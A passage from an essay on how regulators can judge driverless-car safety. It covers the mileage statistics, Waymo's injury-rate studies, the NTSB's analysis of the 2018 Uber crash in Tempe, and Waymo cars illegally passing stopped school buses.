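*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years. If one person died, the distance needed would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. The company would presumably update its software during that time, and strictly speaking, miles driven with the old version are evidence only about that version.

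Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a regulator can learn about them sooner. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires just under four million miles without an injury. No fleet is likely to drive that far without one, but a fleet can still show fairly quickly that it injures fewer people than human drivers do.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven far enough to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers driving up to January 2025 with nobody at the wheel. According to the Department for Transport, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Crashes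 that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists 82% less frequent. A separate study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

These differences are large enough that only a very big error could reverse them, but they don't answer every question a British regulator would have. Waymo's staff carried out the first study, and Waymo supplied its own data for the second. The figure for serious injuries is based on only a few crashes, so the true reduction could be much smaller or larger. The results also come from one company in a few American cities.

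Most importantly for the British standard, the human benchmark covered ordinary drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Excluding those drivers would lower the human crash rate, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. The Department accepts that the figures suggest Waymo is safer than an average driver. It mentions that one operator has also compared its system with a model of an ideal driver who is never tired or distracted.

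The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause an average of about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, with a better than even chance of causing none.

### What a crash rate leaves out

A single crash rate can hide a much higher risk to a small group, such as wheelchair users. Waymo's figures reveal more because they separate pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and regulators could ask for finer divisions as fleets grow. But each division leaves fewer crashes to count, so there is often too little data to judge the risk to the groups a regulator might worry about most.

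A count also doesn't show why a crash happened. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a line of vehicles stopped at a junction and killed a man in one of them. An empty Waymo car was in the same line. A count of every fatal crash involving a self-driving car would include this one, even though no driver in the Waymo's position could have prevented it. To leave out crashes that were someone else's fault, investigators would have to judge fault, and companies would have an interest in how they judged it.

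Near misses don't affect a crash rate at all, however dangerous the driving that led to them.

### The crash in Tempe

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. A person sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. Within days, the city's police chief said the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a human or a computer was driving.

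If that had been the end of the inquiry, a regulator who compares machines with people might have excused the car. The NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, obtained the records of what the software had been doing. They showed roughly this:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changed its classification several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
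| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other" again and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Began to slow the car and sounded an alarm |

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. The first reference driver in UN Regulation 157 would need about 53 metres to stop from that speed. That driver model doesn't cover pedestrians, and a person might not have seen Herzberg in the dark until it was too late. But the car detected her at about twice the distance it needed, so darkness does not explain why it failed to stop.

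The NTSB found several reasons for the failure in the system's design. Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a new object, often a stationary one, and could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Because she was not at a crosswalk, it also never assigned her the goal of crossing. When the software detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, because Uber's engineers wanted to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

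The NTSB put the main blame on the person at the wheel rather than the software. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for poor safety management and Arizona for weak oversight, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and was probably impaired by drugs. The NTSB made these findings about people and organisations without having to decide whether the car was a moral agent.

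Looking inside the software nevertheless helped show who else was at risk, which the collision alone could not have done. A car that hits someone in the dark may have poor sensors, weak brakes or bad rules, and each fault would endanger different people. Better headlights would not have helped here. An engineer who knew that the software dropped its records could predict trouble with anyone it was likely to misclassify, such as a man carrying a mattress, even in daylight. Knowing how it treated people away from crosswalks, the engineer could also predict trouble wherever people cross between junctions.

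Uber could then test the diagnosis. It changed how the software tracked people, removed the one-second delay, and replayed the original sensor data. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software recognised Herzberg 88 metres away and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact. This result supports the diagnosis, but it comes from Uber's own simulation of a single crash, so it doesn't show that the new software was safe in general.

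The investigators were fortunate that the software kept human-readable labels such as "bicycle" and "other", because an end-to-end system might not have done so.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights and a stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus that had stopped in this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the following month. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such violations by late November. In one, a child had just passed in front of the car and was still in the road.

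Nobody was injured in these incidents, so they do not affect Waymo's injury rate. The law is instead the standard for whether the cars behaved correctly, and it is hard to imagine anyone defending their choice.

Waymo would look much better if its cars were compared with human drivers. Surveys of bus drivers suggest that Americans illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, so a car that did it occasionally would be behaving much as human drivers do. Waymo pointed to its strong overall safety record. The school district's police answered that 98% of drivers who receive one ticket for passing a bus never get another, whereas Waymo's cars kept doing it. Because the same software drives all of the cars, their 19 violations seem more like repeat offenses by one driver than single offenses by 19 careless drivers.

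Waymo updated its software in November, and the district recorded further violations afterwards. In December the company issued a recall for about 3,000 vehicles, which changed their software but did not take them off the road. More reports followed, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Such investigations usually take one to two years, so the NTSB's final account of the cause may not appear until 2027 or later.

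A tester can tell that the cars did something wrong, and check whether an update has worked, without that account. She can park a bus by the road, switch on its lights and see what the car does, then move the bus, change the weather and try again. But the failures continued after the first repair, which suggests that Waymo had not fully understood their cause or had not fully removed it. Until someone understands the cause, she has to guess which arrangement of buses, lights and traffic to try next.
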